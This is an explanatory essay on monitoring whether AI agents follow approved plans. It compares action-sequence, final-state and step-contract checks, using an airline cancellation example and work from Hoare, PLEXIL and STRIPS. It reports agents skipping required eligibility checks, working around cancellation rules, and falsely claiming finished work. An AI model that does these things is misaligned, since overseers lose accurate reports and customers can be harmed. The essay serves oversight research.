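# Preconditions, postconditions and invariants as a standard for judging whether an AI agent kept to its plan

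## Three standards for judging whether an agent kept to its plan

An AI agent is a language model connected to outside software, so it can take actions such as looking up a customer's booking, cancelling it and refunding the money. Many agents write a plan before they act, and an overseer (a person or a supervising program) can read the plan and approve it or send it back. After approving a plan, the overseer still needs a way to tell, during the work or afterwards, whether the agent kept to it.

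We can judge whether an agent kept to its plan by comparing its actions with the planned ones, or by ignoring the actions and comparing the result with the intended one. A third standard, which falls between these two, uses conditions that must be true before each step (preconditions), after it (postconditions) and throughout (invariants). Programmers have reasoned with such conditions since the 1960s, and researchers have recently begun to apply them to AI agents.

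### Why approving a plan is not enough

A plan is usually just text in front of the model, and nothing forces the next action to follow from it. In *From Plan to Action*, Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026) describe plans in current coding agents as advisory. They examined 21,120 runs of a bug-fixing agent under eight versions of its instructions. The standard plan was to find the faulty code, reproduce the bug, patch it, and validate the patch. Compliance varied a good deal between models, and GPT-5 mini usually skipped reproducing the bug.

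Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three models write their own plans and then carry them out in an ordinary loop, one action at a time. A rule-based checker passed a run if it contained the declared steps in order, even with extra actions in between. On three of the four benchmarks, between 12% and 45% of runs passed, depending on the model. (The abstract's range of 22–45% omits the lowest result, Gemma's on software repair.) On the fourth, a web-browsing benchmark, 42% to 68% passed. Runs with longer plans passed less often. In a simulated household, Gemma kept to half of its plans with four or five steps and about 5% of those with six or seven. None of the three models is among the strongest of 2026, so these rates may not apply to stronger models.

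It is also unclear how much harm these departures did. The checker fails a run if the agent does two steps in the opposite order, even where the order made no difference. An overseer who wants to catch the departures that matter needs a test that distinguishes them from harmless ones.

The same need arises in the "open agency" model that Eric Drexler proposed for consequential uses of AI. Some models generate alternative plans, others criticise them and help select one, and task-oriented agents carry out the selected plan in small steps under independent monitoring. One capable model could fill all these roles. Drexler's everyday example is travel planning, where the bounded task is making reservations. The scheme loses much of its value if nobody can tell whether the agents' actions match the chosen plan.

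### The three standards

A *tool call* is one request by the agent to outside software, such as a database lookup or a refund. The *trace* is the ordered record of the agent's tool calls. *SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026), a system for checking agents' plans and actions, represents the trace as a list of entries (tool, arguments, result), one for each call. The *state* is everything a condition can refer to at a given moment. It consists of facts about the world, such as whether a booking is active, and facts about the task record, such as whether the agent has looked the booking up. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), a test in which agents serve simulated customers, defines the state similarly, as the databases and the interaction history.

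*Conformance* is agreement between what an agent did and the standard used to judge it. Under the *action-sequence standard*, an agent conforms if it performs the planned actions in the planned order. Working versions are often looser. Oota and colleagues allow extra actions, and the "action matching" option in τ²-Bench requires only that each expected call appear somewhere in the run. Under the *final-state standard*, an agent conforms if it ends in the intended state, however it got there. The database check in τ²-Bench is one example.

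The middle standard uses *step contracts*, each of which attaches conditions to one step of a plan. A precondition must be true before the step may run, a postcondition must be true once it has finished, and any invariants must stay true throughout the step or the whole run. An agent conforms if every condition holds when it should. The standard does not restrict which actions make the conditions true, except where a condition itself mentions an action.

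### An airline cancellation

The running example simplifies one that He and colleagues use, which comes from the airline rules in the τ-bench family of tests. *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces those rules. A customer may cancel any reservation within 24 hours of booking if no part of the trip has been flown. The example leaves out some later cancellations that the full rules allow, such as those of business-class tickets.

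The approved plan has five steps.

| Step | Precondition | Postcondition |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Look up the reservation | The customer has named a reservation and asked to cancel it | The record holds its flights, booking time and amount paid |
| 2. Confirm that no flight has been flown | The record holds the reservation's flights | The record holds a yes-or-no answer for this reservation |
| 3. Compute the hours since booking | The record holds the booking time | The record holds the correct number of hours |
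| 4. Cancel if the number is at most 24 | The record shows, for this same reservation, no flown flight and at most 24 hours since booking | The airline's database lists the reservation as cancelled |
| 5. Refund the amount on the reservation | The reservation is cancelled, no refund has gone out, and the requested amount equals the amount in the record | The airline has issued one refund of exactly that amount |

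The invariant is that every call in the run that changes a booking or moves money must concern the reservation the customer asked to cancel. If either check fails, the agent may not run the cancellation and should refuse the request, leaving the reservation unchanged.

Step 4's precondition in the table is that the agent has *established*, before it cancels, that no flight has been flown. This is a condition on the record, whereas requiring only that no flight has been flown would be a condition on the world. The rule in He and colleagues' paper is also about the record. Every cancellation in the trace must follow a check of the same reservation that found no flown flights.

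### Three runs

Suppose that a customer asks to cancel reservation A, booked twelve hours ago and not yet flown.

In the **swapped checks** case, the agent computes the hours before confirming the flown status, but otherwise follows the plan. This violates the action-sequence standard. It meets the final-state standard because the final state is correct. It also satisfies the step contracts, because computing the hours requires only the booking time, which the lookup supplied, and the cancellation requires both answers but allows them in either order.

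Rejecting such a run can block a harmless action that the customer asked for. In an example from He and colleagues, a customer asks the agent to cancel one reservation and look up another. The agent tries the lookup when the plan's next action is the cancellation. Their system's strict mode permits only the actions that the plan allows at that point, so it blocks the lookup. Its condition-checking mode allows the lookup because reading a reservation breaks no rule.

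In the skipped-check run, the agent looks up reservation A, computes twelve hours, and cancels and refunds without checking whether any flights were flown. The run passes the final-state standard because the reservation happens to be eligible, so the database ends up correct. It fails the action-sequence standard because a step is missing. It also fails the step contracts at the cancellation, because the record doesn't show whether any flights were flown.

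The customer got what the rules allow, which is a reason to question that verdict. But when the agent cancelled, it did not know that the rules allowed it to, and the same behaviour on a partly flown trip would have cancelled a reservation that the airline does not permit anyone to cancel. The agent's actions were safe only because of the details of this booking, whereas the overseer had approved a procedure that is safe for every booking.

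He and colleagues report one such run, in which a customer wanted two reservations cancelled. The agent, running on GPT-5.4-mini, upgraded one to business class and cancelled both without checking whether flights on either had already been flown. The benchmark graded the run by comparing databases and gave it full credit. He and colleagues also count the upgrade as a forbidden way around the eligibility rules. This is more debatable, because the resulting database seems to have matched the benchmark's own answer key.

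Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, tried to measure how common such successes are. They ran GPT-5, Kimi-K2-Thinking and Mistral-Large-3 on τ-bench's airline and retail tasks, and had GPT-5 judge each run on six criteria of proper conduct. Between 27% and 78% of the successes, depending on model and domain, failed at least one criterion. They checked all 131 such airline cases by hand and agreed with the judge on 94–95% of them. But these failures include more than skipped steps, and many are misstatements to the customer, such as an invented policy or a wrong price. In the airline cases, disallowed actions made up 35% of GPT-5's errors, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's. Conditions on tool calls apply mainly to these actions.

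The final-state standard seems to catch skipped checks when they lead to a bad cancellation. *NOMOS* (2026), which turns written policies into checks on tool calls, points out that an ineligible cancellation in τ²-Bench leaves the database wrong, so the benchmark already scores it as a failure. The two standards therefore disagree only when the agent skips the check and the cancellation happens to be eligible. But the final-state standard depends on knowing in advance how the database should look at the end. A benchmark's designer decides this beforehand. An airline handling a live request has to work it out, partly by checking whether the flight has been flown.

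In this run, the agent runs all the checks on reservation A and then cancels the wrong reservation, B. The run fails the final-state standard because A is still active and B is gone, but a check of the final state can only report the loss afterwards. Under the action-sequence standard, the run fails if the comparison includes the arguments of each call and passes if it covers only which tools the agent used. The run fails the step contracts before any damage occurs, because the record holds no checks for B. A *monitor*, software outside the agent that evaluates the conditions, can therefore refuse the call.

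Whether a contract catches an error depends on which conditions its author wrote down. Suppose instead that the agent misreads the request from the start and looks up, checks and cancels B, which is also recent and unflown. The flown-status rule quoted from He and colleagues is satisfied because both calls name the same reservation. Only the invariant is violated, because it ties every change to the customer's own request.

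Grading the actions, instead of passing or failing them, does not rescue the action-sequence standard here. Liu and colleagues score compliance as the cube root of a product of three fractions: the share of planned phases that occur, the share that occur in the right relative order, and the planned phases as a share of all phases either planned or observed. Treating the five airline steps as phases gives the following scores:

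- swapped checks: (1 × 4/5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.93
- skipped check: (4/5 × 4/5 × 1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.86
- wrong reservation: (1 × 1 × 1)^(1/3) = 1

The worst run gets a perfect score because a phase records the kind of action the agent took but not what it acted on. Closeness to the planned actions is therefore a poor guide to how serious a departure was. This is not a criticism of the score in its own setting, where the aim was to see whether coding agents follow a general workflow.

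### Hoare triples

The idea of stating what must hold before and after a step comes from attempts to prove computer programs correct. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) introduced a notation that programmers now usually write as {P} C {Q}. It means that if P is true before C starts, Q will be true when C finishes. For step 4, P is that the record shows that reservation A is unflown and at most 24 hours old, C is the call that cancels A, and Q is that the database lists A as cancelled.

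Triples can be chained by Hoare's rule of composition. If {P} C₁ {R} and {R} C₂ {Q} both hold, then so does {P} C₁; C₂ {Q}. In the airline plan, the lookup puts the flights and the booking time into the record, and the two checks need this information to start. If each step delivers what later steps rely on, and nothing undoes it in between, the conditions on single steps together provide a guarantee about the whole plan.

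Hoare also observed that a programmer may replace any subroutine with another that meets the same criterion of correctness. The middle standard's tolerance for variation comes from this idea, which later theorists developed as refinement.

The notation has two limits that matter for agents. First, Hoare intended a triple to apply only if the program successfully terminates. An agent that computes the hours and then gives up violates no triple, even though the customer's booking remains uncancelled. The final-state standard handles this case better. Second, {P} C {Q} guarantees nothing when P is false, and it doesn't prohibit running C in that case. The triple for step 4 therefore doesn't, on its own, rule out skipping the check.

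The methods also differ, because Hoare derived his triples from the text of the program, and a language model has no comparable text from which its next action can be derived. Even after someone has proved a plan correct, a monitor therefore still has to check the conditions on the trace during the run.

### Design by contract and the rule of blame

Meyer (1992), in *Applying “Design by Contract”*, turned the precondition into an obligation, as in an ordinary commercial contract. In his example, a customer in Paris brings a courier a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no side longer than 2 metres, and pays 100 francs. The courier must deliver it across the city within four hours, but need not deal with packages that are too heavy, too big or unpaid. In software, the code that calls a routine (the client) must meet the precondition, and the routine (the supplier) must then meet the postcondition.

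It follows that a failed precondition is the caller's fault and a failed postcondition is the routine's. According to the tutorial for Eiffel, the language Meyer designed around contracts, a broken invariant is also the routine's fault. Under a principle Meyer called No Hidden Clauses, a caller that meets every stated condition is entitled to the result, and no further conditions may apply. Similarly, an overseer who adopts a contract for an agent cannot later fault the agent for missing a requirement that the contract didn't state.

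When an agent calls a tool, the agent is the client. The τ-bench airline rules divide the work between them much as Meyer would. Under these rules, the cancellation tool does not check eligibility, so the agent must do so before calling it. If the agent asks the tool to cancel a trip that has already been flown, the tool will cancel it, and the agent is at fault. If the tool reports success but the reservation stays active, the postcondition has failed and the tool is at fault. The system that He and colleagues built aborts the run in that case, on the grounds that the tool's contract was wrong and any proof that relies on it is worthless.

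The rule requires a clear distinction between caller and routine, which can be hard to draw with an agent. If a tool returns the wrong number of hours in step 3, the tool is at fault. But if the model does the subtraction itself and gets the same wrong number, the agent is the routine and has failed its own postcondition. Assume-guarantee contracts offer another way to draw the distinction, by pairing what the environment must supply with what the agent must then ensure.

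The Eiffel tutorial restricts contracts to relations between two pieces of software, so they do not cover the customer. It leaves mistaken human input to ordinary checks. A customer who reads out the wrong reservation number breaks no contract, and the agent could then carry out all five steps on the wrong booking without a fault. Guarding against that takes an extra step in the plan, such as reading the flights back to the customer before cancelling.

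## Checking conditions before, during and after a step

During a run, the monitor evaluates each step contract. It sits between the agent and its tools and receives every call before the outside software does.

### The checking loop

Suppose the agent proposes a call, such as cancelling reservation A. The monitor then follows a procedure like this one:

```
when the agent proposes call c for step s:
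    before = read_state()
    if precondition(s, before, c) is not TRUE, or c would break an invariant:
        block c, tell the agent which condition failed, let it replan
    else:
        write "c attempted" in the task record
        run c, aborting it if an invariant becomes FALSE
        after = read_state()
        if an invariant is FALSE: stop and alert the overseer
        test postcondition(s, before, after, c)
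        while the answer is UNKNOWN and time remains: wait, read, test again
        if TRUE: continue to the next step
        if FALSE and repeating c is safe: retry from the top
        otherwise: replan or stop
```

An agent can usually recover easily from a blocked call. If it forgot to check whether any flights had already been flown, it learns that the check is missing, runs it and proposes the cancellation again. A failed postcondition is harder to deal with because the call has already run. Retrying makes sense if the call had no effect and might work the next time. If it would fail again for the same reason, the agent needs a new plan. If the call did only part of its work, a person may have to sort out the result.

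The UNKNOWN answer covers cases where the monitor cannot yet tell. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Kalappurackal Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026) gives two examples. A request can time out after the server has acted on it, and a change can take a while to become visible to other programs reading the data. The paper's software retries an ambiguous call only after a separate read confirms that the change is absent. In 300 simulated runs with Gemini Flash-Lite, about half of which used this rule, the rule reduced duplicate actions, such as a second welcome message, while task success stayed about the same. But the algorithm skips the read whenever the tool reports success, so it would accept a half-finished change that the tool reported as complete. The loop above tests the postcondition whether or not the tool reports success.

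Checks during a step are limited because a monitor can rarely observe a call while it runs. Sismic, a program that runs state diagrams with contracts attached, has the same limit. Its manual, *Design by Contract for statecharts*, says that the program tests a transition's invariants once before the transition and once after. If a tool cancelled reservation B and reinstated it within one call, a monitor working this way would not detect the change. The airline plan's invariant mostly avoids this problem because it restricts which reservation a call may name, and the monitor can test that before the call runs.

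### PLEXIL

Researchers at NASA and Carnegie Mellon University designed a language called PLEXIL around such checks, for spacecraft that must act without waiting for instructions from Earth. *Plan Execution Interchange Language (PLEXIL)* (Estlin, Jónsson and colleagues, 2006) describes a plan as a tree of nodes, each of which sends a command, sets a variable or groups other nodes. PLEXIL's overview (2021) lists prototype rovers, drilling equipment and a demonstration for the International Space Station among the language's uses.

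A node's start, end and repeat conditions control its execution. The executive (the program that runs the plan) uses the node's precondition, postcondition and invariant only to monitor that execution, and the node fails if any of them is false when checked. A node waits while its start condition is false. Once the start condition becomes true, the executive tests the precondition, and if that is false, the node fails without running.

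In the airline plan, the start condition for the cancellation would be that both checks have finished, and the precondition would be that both results allow it. If the plan put the results in the start condition instead and the flight had already been flown, the agent would keep waiting for a condition that could never be met, when it should refuse the request.

PLEXIL also lets the plan say what happens after a failure. In a rover scenario that Estlin and colleagues work through, the drive to a location has an invariant about the estimated arrival time. If the invariant fails, the executive aborts the drive and another node tells the rover to stop. (The inequality in the printed plan appears to be reversed, so a rover that was on schedule would abort and a late one would carry on. An executive would enforce that condition as written.)

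Like the loop above, PLEXIL has a third truth value, unknown, for cases such as a sensor that has not yet reported. Its designers seem to have changed how it treats an unknown precondition. *A Formal Analysis Framework for PLEXIL* (Dowek, Muñoz and Păsăreanu) analyses a version in which a node fails if its precondition is unknown. According to PLEXIL's semantics manual (2021), the node runs unless its precondition is false. Under the later rule, an agent could cancel a trip because the lookup of the trip's flown flights returned no result. The earlier rule is safer for a step like this, but it blocks legitimate cancellations whenever the lookup is not working.

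### ToolGate

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) applies Hoare triples to language models' tool calls. It keeps a "symbolic state" S, a list of entries that each have a key, a value and a type. For a question about today's weather in New York, S starts with the question, the location and the date. Each tool *t* has a contract {Pₜ} *t* {Qₜ}. The precondition Pₜ is a test on S, and the postcondition Qₜ is a test on both S and the tool's result *r*.

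When the model asks for a tool, ToolGate retrieves ten candidates whose descriptions fit the request and ranks them. It then gives every tool with a false precondition a probability of zero:

p(t) = rank(t) · 1[S ⊨ Pₜ] / Σ rank(t′) · 1[S ⊨ Pₜ′]

Here 1[S ⊨ Pₜ] equals 1 if S satisfies the precondition and 0 if it does not, and the sum runs over all the candidates. After the chosen tool returns *r*, the state changes by this rule:

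- If Qₜ(S, r) is true and *r* is well formed, the new state is Updateₜ(S, r).
- Otherwise the state stays as S, and ToolGate discards *r* and tries the next candidate.

Everything added to the state must first pass a test, except what the user's question supplied. This keeps later steps from relying on an invented or empty result.

In the weather example, the first tool returns 72 degrees and sunny, which answers the question, but ToolGate discards the answer and calls a second tool because the contract also requires a humidity figure. This wastes one call, but the same rule could be expensive with refunds. If a refund went through but the tool's response lacked a required field, ToolGate would leave its state unchanged, as if no money had gone out, and move on to another refund tool. This is why the loop above records the attempt before it runs the call.

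Liu, Peng and colleagues tested ToolGate with four models on two benchmarks. With GPT-5.2 it completed 57.0% of tasks on average across three groups from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real tool servers, against 51.5% for ToolChain*, the best rival method. The groups are small. In repository management, the lead was 15 tasks against 13, out of 33. Removing the postcondition check or all the contracts cost more than the 5.5-point lead over ToolChain*, and removing the precondition check cost slightly less:

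| Version of ToolGate (GPT-5.2) | Average success on MCP-Universe |
|---|---|
| Full system | 57.0% |
| No precondition check | 52.5% |
| No postcondition check | 46.2% |
| No contracts | 37.6% |

On MCP-Universe, the contracts rejected 29.4% of tool calls, 17.6% at the precondition and 11.8% at the postcondition. The largest categories of rejection were invented values or identifiers (8.4%) and empty results (6.3%), which tools often return with a success code. Liu, Peng and colleagues do not report how many rejections were mistaken, and they measured whether the agent completed tasks, not whether it kept to a plan. The paper's conclusion describes ToolGate as a benchmark of when models should refuse to use tools, which does not match the rest of the text and is a reason for some caution about the figures.

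For the airline plan, ToolGate would also need to generate the call's arguments before testing the precondition, so that it tests the complete call. The published algorithm tests the precondition first, so the precondition cannot compare the reservation being cancelled with the one the agent checked. However, the count of invented identifiers suggests that the working system does look at arguments somewhere.

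### Conditions on the world and conditions on the record

ToolGate's state is a record of what tools have returned, so its preconditions test that record. A PLEXIL precondition can also look up a fact about the world at the moment of the test. Suppose an agent is about to cancel reservation A, which is allowed only if no flight has been flown. A condition on the world tests whether that is true now, while a condition on the record tests whether an earlier check of A returned that answer. The two give different verdicts if no flight has been flown but no earlier check returned that answer, or if an earlier check returned it but a flight has been flown.

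| What happens | World condition | Record condition |
|---|---|---|
| The agent checks A, and no flight has left | Allows the cancellation | Allows the cancellation |
| The agent skips the check, and no flight has left | Allows the cancellation | Blocks the cancellation |
| The agent skips the check, and a flight has left | Blocks the cancellation | Blocks the cancellation |
| The agent checks A, and a flight leaves before the cancellation | Blocks the cancellation | Allows the cancellation |

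The second row covers the skipped check from the airline example. Testing the world condition cannot reveal the skipped check, because the condition is true whether or not the agent knew it was.

If the monitor can read the airline's database, it can look up the flights itself and stop every bad cancellation, so the check the agent skipped seems redundant for this step. But often the monitor can't read the database, and some approved checks have no separate fact to look up. If the plan requires the agent to ask the customer before cancelling, the only evidence is a record that it asked. An overseer may also want to know that the agent skips approved steps, since it may skip others that no monitor backs up.

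Conditions on the record and conditions on the outside world work well together. In an example from PLEXIL's language reference (2023), a precondition requires a step called Request_Human_Consent to have finished and also looks up a value in the outside world. But requiring only that the step finished is a weak check, because PLEXIL stores whether a step finished separately from whether it succeeded. A consent request that failed would also satisfy the condition. The condition should specify the answer the step must have returned.

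A condition should name what the step acts on as well as the tool it uses. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026) tested rules that check the record of an agent extracting figures from technical datasheets. In 50 runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the experimenters withheld tools that the agent was supposed to use. The final figures were still correct, so scoring them caught none of these runs. The rules caught all 50, which was close to guaranteed because they checked for exactly the tools that were withheld. The rules failed when the agent used all the right tools on the wrong datasheet, because they tested only whether the tools appeared in the record.

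### When the state changes after the check

In the last row of the table, the agent follows the plan and the cancellation is still wrong. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, where a condition changes between the check and the action. The same problem can occur with the 24-hour rule if the agent computes 23.9 hours, spends ten minutes talking to the customer, and then cancels after the deadline while the record still shows 23.9.

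How much this matters depends on the fact being checked. The booking time never changes, so the monitor can take it from the record and recompute the hours when the call arrives. Whether a flight has left can change at any moment, so it needs a fresh lookup. Even a fresh lookup gives the monitor only a copy of the outside value. In Dowek and colleagues' model of PLEXIL, a plan likewise reads a local copy of outside values, which the executive updates from time to time.

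Lilienthal and Hong (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for gaps between a check and the action that relies on it in 66 simulated banking, travel, messaging and office tasks, each needing at least two tool calls. They reviewed the tasks by hand and found that in 56 of them, a later call relied on an earlier reading that could have gone out of date. A task counted even if nothing changed during a run, so these are opportunities for error. In the messaging tasks, combining the check and the action in one tool cut the average gap from 1.70 seconds to 0.07, because the model no longer had to reason between them.

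Lilienthal and Hong's automatic detector, which used GPT-4o to interpret the tool descriptions, caught only 25% of the vulnerable sequences in the benchmark's own solutions and 14% of those in the agent's plans. They also report that their defences together reduced the share of executed runs with a gap from 12% to 8%. Those two percentages are hard to reconcile with the 55 of 66 plans that they had labelled vulnerable by hand, but they may count only the gaps that the detector flagged.

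In more recent tests, the experimenters cause the change themselves. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (2026) alters a file before the agent reads it and restores the original text right after the read, so the agent has an outdated copy. *EnvOS* (2026) changes a value after a web page has shown it to the agent and before the agent saves something based on it. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, cites work that found the same weakness in ten open-source browser agents. Because the changes in these benchmarks are deliberate, the results don't measure how often an airline's checks would go stale in ordinary use.

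Even a short gap between checking a condition and acting on it leaves time for the condition to become false. Only the system that stores the data can close the gap completely, by testing the condition and making the change as one indivisible operation. The airline would need a tool that cancels a reservation only if no flight on it has left.

### When a tool reports a success that did not happen

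A postcondition check is only as reliable as its evidence, and the easiest evidence to obtain is the tool's own response. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied command-line programs that ask a question before acting. Seven of the eight agent systems examined close the program's input by default when no terminal is attached, so the question gets no answer. In 18 of 156 tests with closed input, the program reported success without doing what the command requested, as when a cleanup command deleted nothing.

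*SilentProbe* (2026) examined a similar problem in web services by altering requests to 27 vendors' services so that each broke a documented constraint. None of the 111 requests failed silently when a program could check the constraint, but 44 of 61 did when the documentation stated it only in prose.

ToolGate's postconditions test the returned result, so they catch an empty response but not a well-formed confirmation of something that never happened. The airline plan instead requires the database to list the reservation as cancelled, which takes a separate read to check. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026), about an agent that runs laboratory equipment, requires such a read after every command. In one case the control software accepted a badly formed command and then discarded it, so the caller treated a power supply as on when it was off.

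Agents also claim to have completed tasks that they failed. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 runs of τ²-Bench by eight models. In 616 runs, or 6% of the total and 36% of the failed runs, the agent failed the task but said in its last message that it was done. Among failed runs, the share was 45% for airline tasks and 47% for retail tasks, and it ranged by model from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. Advani sorted the messages by their wording, so in some of the 616 runs the agent may have truthfully reported one action but got another wrong.

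In telecom tasks, where the simulated customer can check the result independently, the share was only 3%. This fits the idea that an outside check discourages false claims, but 15 cases from one group of tasks can't establish it. Other language models did poorly at judging whether a run had succeeded. The best one Advani tried scored 0.64, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A monitor should therefore read the database rather than rely on a model's opinion of the transcript.

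The problem persists in models newer than these. *AgentDecept* (2026) describes a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro used up its query quota, deleted no emails, and reported that it had deleted all the eligible ones. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic now scores false claims of completion in its published reports on the Claude 5 models.

Agents seem to report failures much more honestly when they are told that a call failed. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that agents made up a value, or a reason for not giving one, after 10–25% of tool failures, depending on the prompt. Most of this happened when nothing in the tool's response marked the failure, and agents that were told of a failure reported it honestly. A monitor that turns a failed postcondition into an explicit failure message may therefore also make the agent's own reports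 more reliable. Pressure in the prompt may matter too. In *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026), six models falsely reported success in 22.8% of responses after a failure, but for the three models tested first, the rate was 85% when the scenario forced a choice and near zero under neutral instructions.

### Steps that cannot be undone

If the agent refunds the wrong amount, checking the postcondition will reveal the error only after the money has gone. PLEXIL therefore reverses the change when a node that sets one of its own variables fails, but when a node that sends a command fails, the executive can only ask the outside system to abort and wait for a reply. Aborting also takes time. On the X-ray mirror equipment, a full shutdown took about 30 seconds, and the abort command returned long before the machine was safe.

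Yang and colleagues describe a worse example. A migration script asked for confirmation before deleting a database, but its input was closed, so it went ahead by default and reported success. The agent then said the data was still there. Checking a postcondition would have revealed the loss but not restored the data.

The precondition of an irreversible step must therefore cover everything that has to be right. In step 5 of the airline plan, for example, the precondition covers the amount and any earlier refund. If the postcondition fails after the step, the agent can stop before later steps rely on the mistake and bring in a person while the airline can still contact the customer.

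If the refund goes through but the response gets lost, a simple retry pays the customer twice. To prevent this, Kalappurackal Mansoor and colleagues attach an *idempotency key* to each call, an identifier that lets the server recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once. If the server doesn't support these keys, the monitor can check for the refund before retrying, though it would miss one that appears just after the check. If the monitor can't check either, the safest response is to stop and ask a person.

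## Deriving a step's conditions from the rest of the plan

A person who writes a monitor's conditions one step at a time can easily overlook something that a later step relies on. If each action has a description of what it needs and what it changes, a program can work backward from the plan's goal to compute what must be true before each step.

### STRIPS actions

*STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) introduced a planning program for a mobile robot, and later planning research adopted its way of describing actions. STRIPS represents the world as a list of facts. Each action has a precondition, a *delete list* of facts that it makes false, and an *add list* of facts that it makes true. To go through a door from room 1 to room 2, for example, the robot must be in room 1 and the door must connect the two rooms. The action deletes the robot's old location and adds the new one. STRIPS assumes that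 facts on neither list stay the same.

The refund in the airline plan would look like this:

- **Precondition:** reservation A is cancelled, no refund has gone out, and the record holds the amount.
- **Deletes:** no refund has gone out.
- **Adds:** the airline has refunded exactly that amount.

### Working backwards through the airline plan

Dijkstra's *Guarded commands, non-determinacy and formal derivation of programs* (1975) defined the *weakest precondition* wp(S, R), which is true in exactly those starting states from which the program S is certain to finish with R true. The precondition in a Hoare triple only has to be sufficient, so it can be stronger than the weakest one. A monitor that enforces a stronger condition blocks some runs that would have succeeded.

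For two steps in a row, Dijkstra's rule is to start with the last one:

wp(S₁; S₂, R) = wp(S₁, wp(S₂, R))

With STRIPS actions, this calculation needs only simple operations on lists of facts, and planning researchers call it *regression*. To regress a set of facts ψ through an action *a*, remove the facts that *a* adds and include the facts that *a* requires:

R[ψ, a] = (ψ \ ADD(a)) ∪ PRE(a)

If *a* deletes anything in ψ, no starting state will do. This is essentially the definition that Muise, McIlraith and Beck (2011), in *Monitoring the Execution of Partial-Order Plans via Regression*, use. (Their printed version also requires every fact that *a* adds to be in ψ. That would rule out actions with side effects, including some in their own examples, so it is probably a slip.)

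The goal of the airline plan is that reservation A is cancelled and the airline has refunded the exact amount. Regressing the goal through the refund and then through the cancellation gives:

| Point in the plan | What must be true |
|---|---|
| After step 5 (the goal) | A is cancelled, and the airline has refunded the amount |
| Before step 5 (refund) | A is cancelled, no refund has gone out, and the record holds the amount |
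| Before step 4 (cancel) | No refund has gone out, the record holds the amount, and the record shows no flown flight and at most 24 hours since booking |

The condition before step 4 is stronger than the original plan's precondition for step 4, which covered only the two eligibility checks. With the original precondition, the agent could cancel the booking even if the record didn't hold the amount to refund. It would discover the problem at step 5, after the customer had lost the booking.

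Before step 4, the record must show that no flight has been flown. The flown check in step 2 can record that only if it is true, so before step 2 the flights must actually be unflown. Regression has turned a condition on the record into a condition on the world, and the agent can't yet know whether it holds.

Real plans deal with this by branching. Dijkstra's rule for a branch with guards B₁ to Bₙ (the tests that decide which way to go) is:

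wp(IF, R) = (B₁ ∨ … ∨ Bₙ) ∧ (B₁ ⇒ wp(S₁, R)) ∧ … ∧ (Bₙ ⇒ wp(Sₙ, R))

At least one guard must be true, and every branch whose guard is true must lead to an acceptable result. If the airline also counts a correct refusal as acceptable, the agent can start the plan without knowing whether the trip is eligible.

Regression derives what the goal and the rules written into the plan require of earlier steps, so it cannot supply an airline rule that the plan leaves out. The cancellation tool will cancel a trip that has already been flown, so the flown check is not one of the conditions the tool needs to work. The check appears in the table only because the plan's author wrote the airline's rule into step 4.

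### Triangle tables

Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972), in *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, stored these conditions in what they called a *triangle table*. For the last two steps of the airline plan, it would look like this:

| | True before step 4 | Added by step 4 | Added by step 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Needed for step 4** | The record shows no flown flight and at most 24 hours | | |
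| **Needed for step 5** | No refund has gone out; the record holds the amount | A is cancelled | |
| **Needed for the goal** | | A is cancelled | The airline has refunded the amount |

A full table also lists side effects that no later step needs, and the planner marks the facts that matter. The *kernel* of a step consists of the marked facts in its row and the rows below, except those that this step or a later one will add. The kernel of step 5 is that A is cancelled, no refund has gone out and the record holds the amount. The kernel of step 4 is everything in the first column. Regression gave the same conditions.

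A program called PLANEX used the kernels to carry out the plan. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) had described an earlier version. Before each action, PLANEX tested the goal row, then the kernel of the last step, then the kernels of earlier steps in reverse order until it found one that was true. It ran that kernel's step and started testing again from the goal row.

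If the cancellation fails and changes nothing, the kernel of step 4 is still true and PLANEX repeats the step. If the airline has already cancelled A, the kernel of step 5 is true and PLANEX skips to the refund. A change to the customer's seat affects no fact in any kernel, so PLANEX ignores it. If a refund has gone out but A is still active, no kernel is true and PLANEX triggers replanning.

Fikes and colleagues describe an imaginary scenario (their robot couldn't close windows) in which a robot plans to push a box under a window and climb on it to close the window. The robot finds another box already there, and PLANEX uses that one instead. This works because the stored plan has a placeholder where the original plan named a particular box. The same kind of substitution would be dangerous with bookings, because reservation B can't replace reservation A. PLANEX fills in the placeholders for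 anything named in the goal before the run starts, so the airline's goal has to name reservation A.

Skipping steps can also skip checks that the overseer wanted. Suppose a colleague cancelled A by mistake, although one of its flights had already been flown. Once the agent has looked up the reservation, the kernel of step 5 is true. PLANEX would then refund the customer without running either eligibility check, because kernels contain only what the *remaining* steps and the goal need. An overseer who wants the checks in every case can add their results to the goal, which puts each result in the kernel of every step after the check that supplies it.

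### Later work on monitoring by regression

Fritz and McIlraith (2007), in *Monitoring Plan Optimality During Execution*, generalised the PLANEX procedure to richer ways of describing actions. They annotated each step with the regression of the goal and of all the remaining preconditions. They proved that, if the actions are described correctly, the procedure runs a step exactly when the plan would still reach the goal from that step but not from any later one.

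A plan can still work after it has stopped being the best one. In robot football, one of Fritz and McIlraith's motivating cases, the program observes the field about ten times a second and must decide each time whether to plan again. They therefore also stored the conditions under which the chosen plan would remain at least as good as the alternatives. In simulated tests, rechecking those conditions was on average about a hundred times faster than making a new plan.

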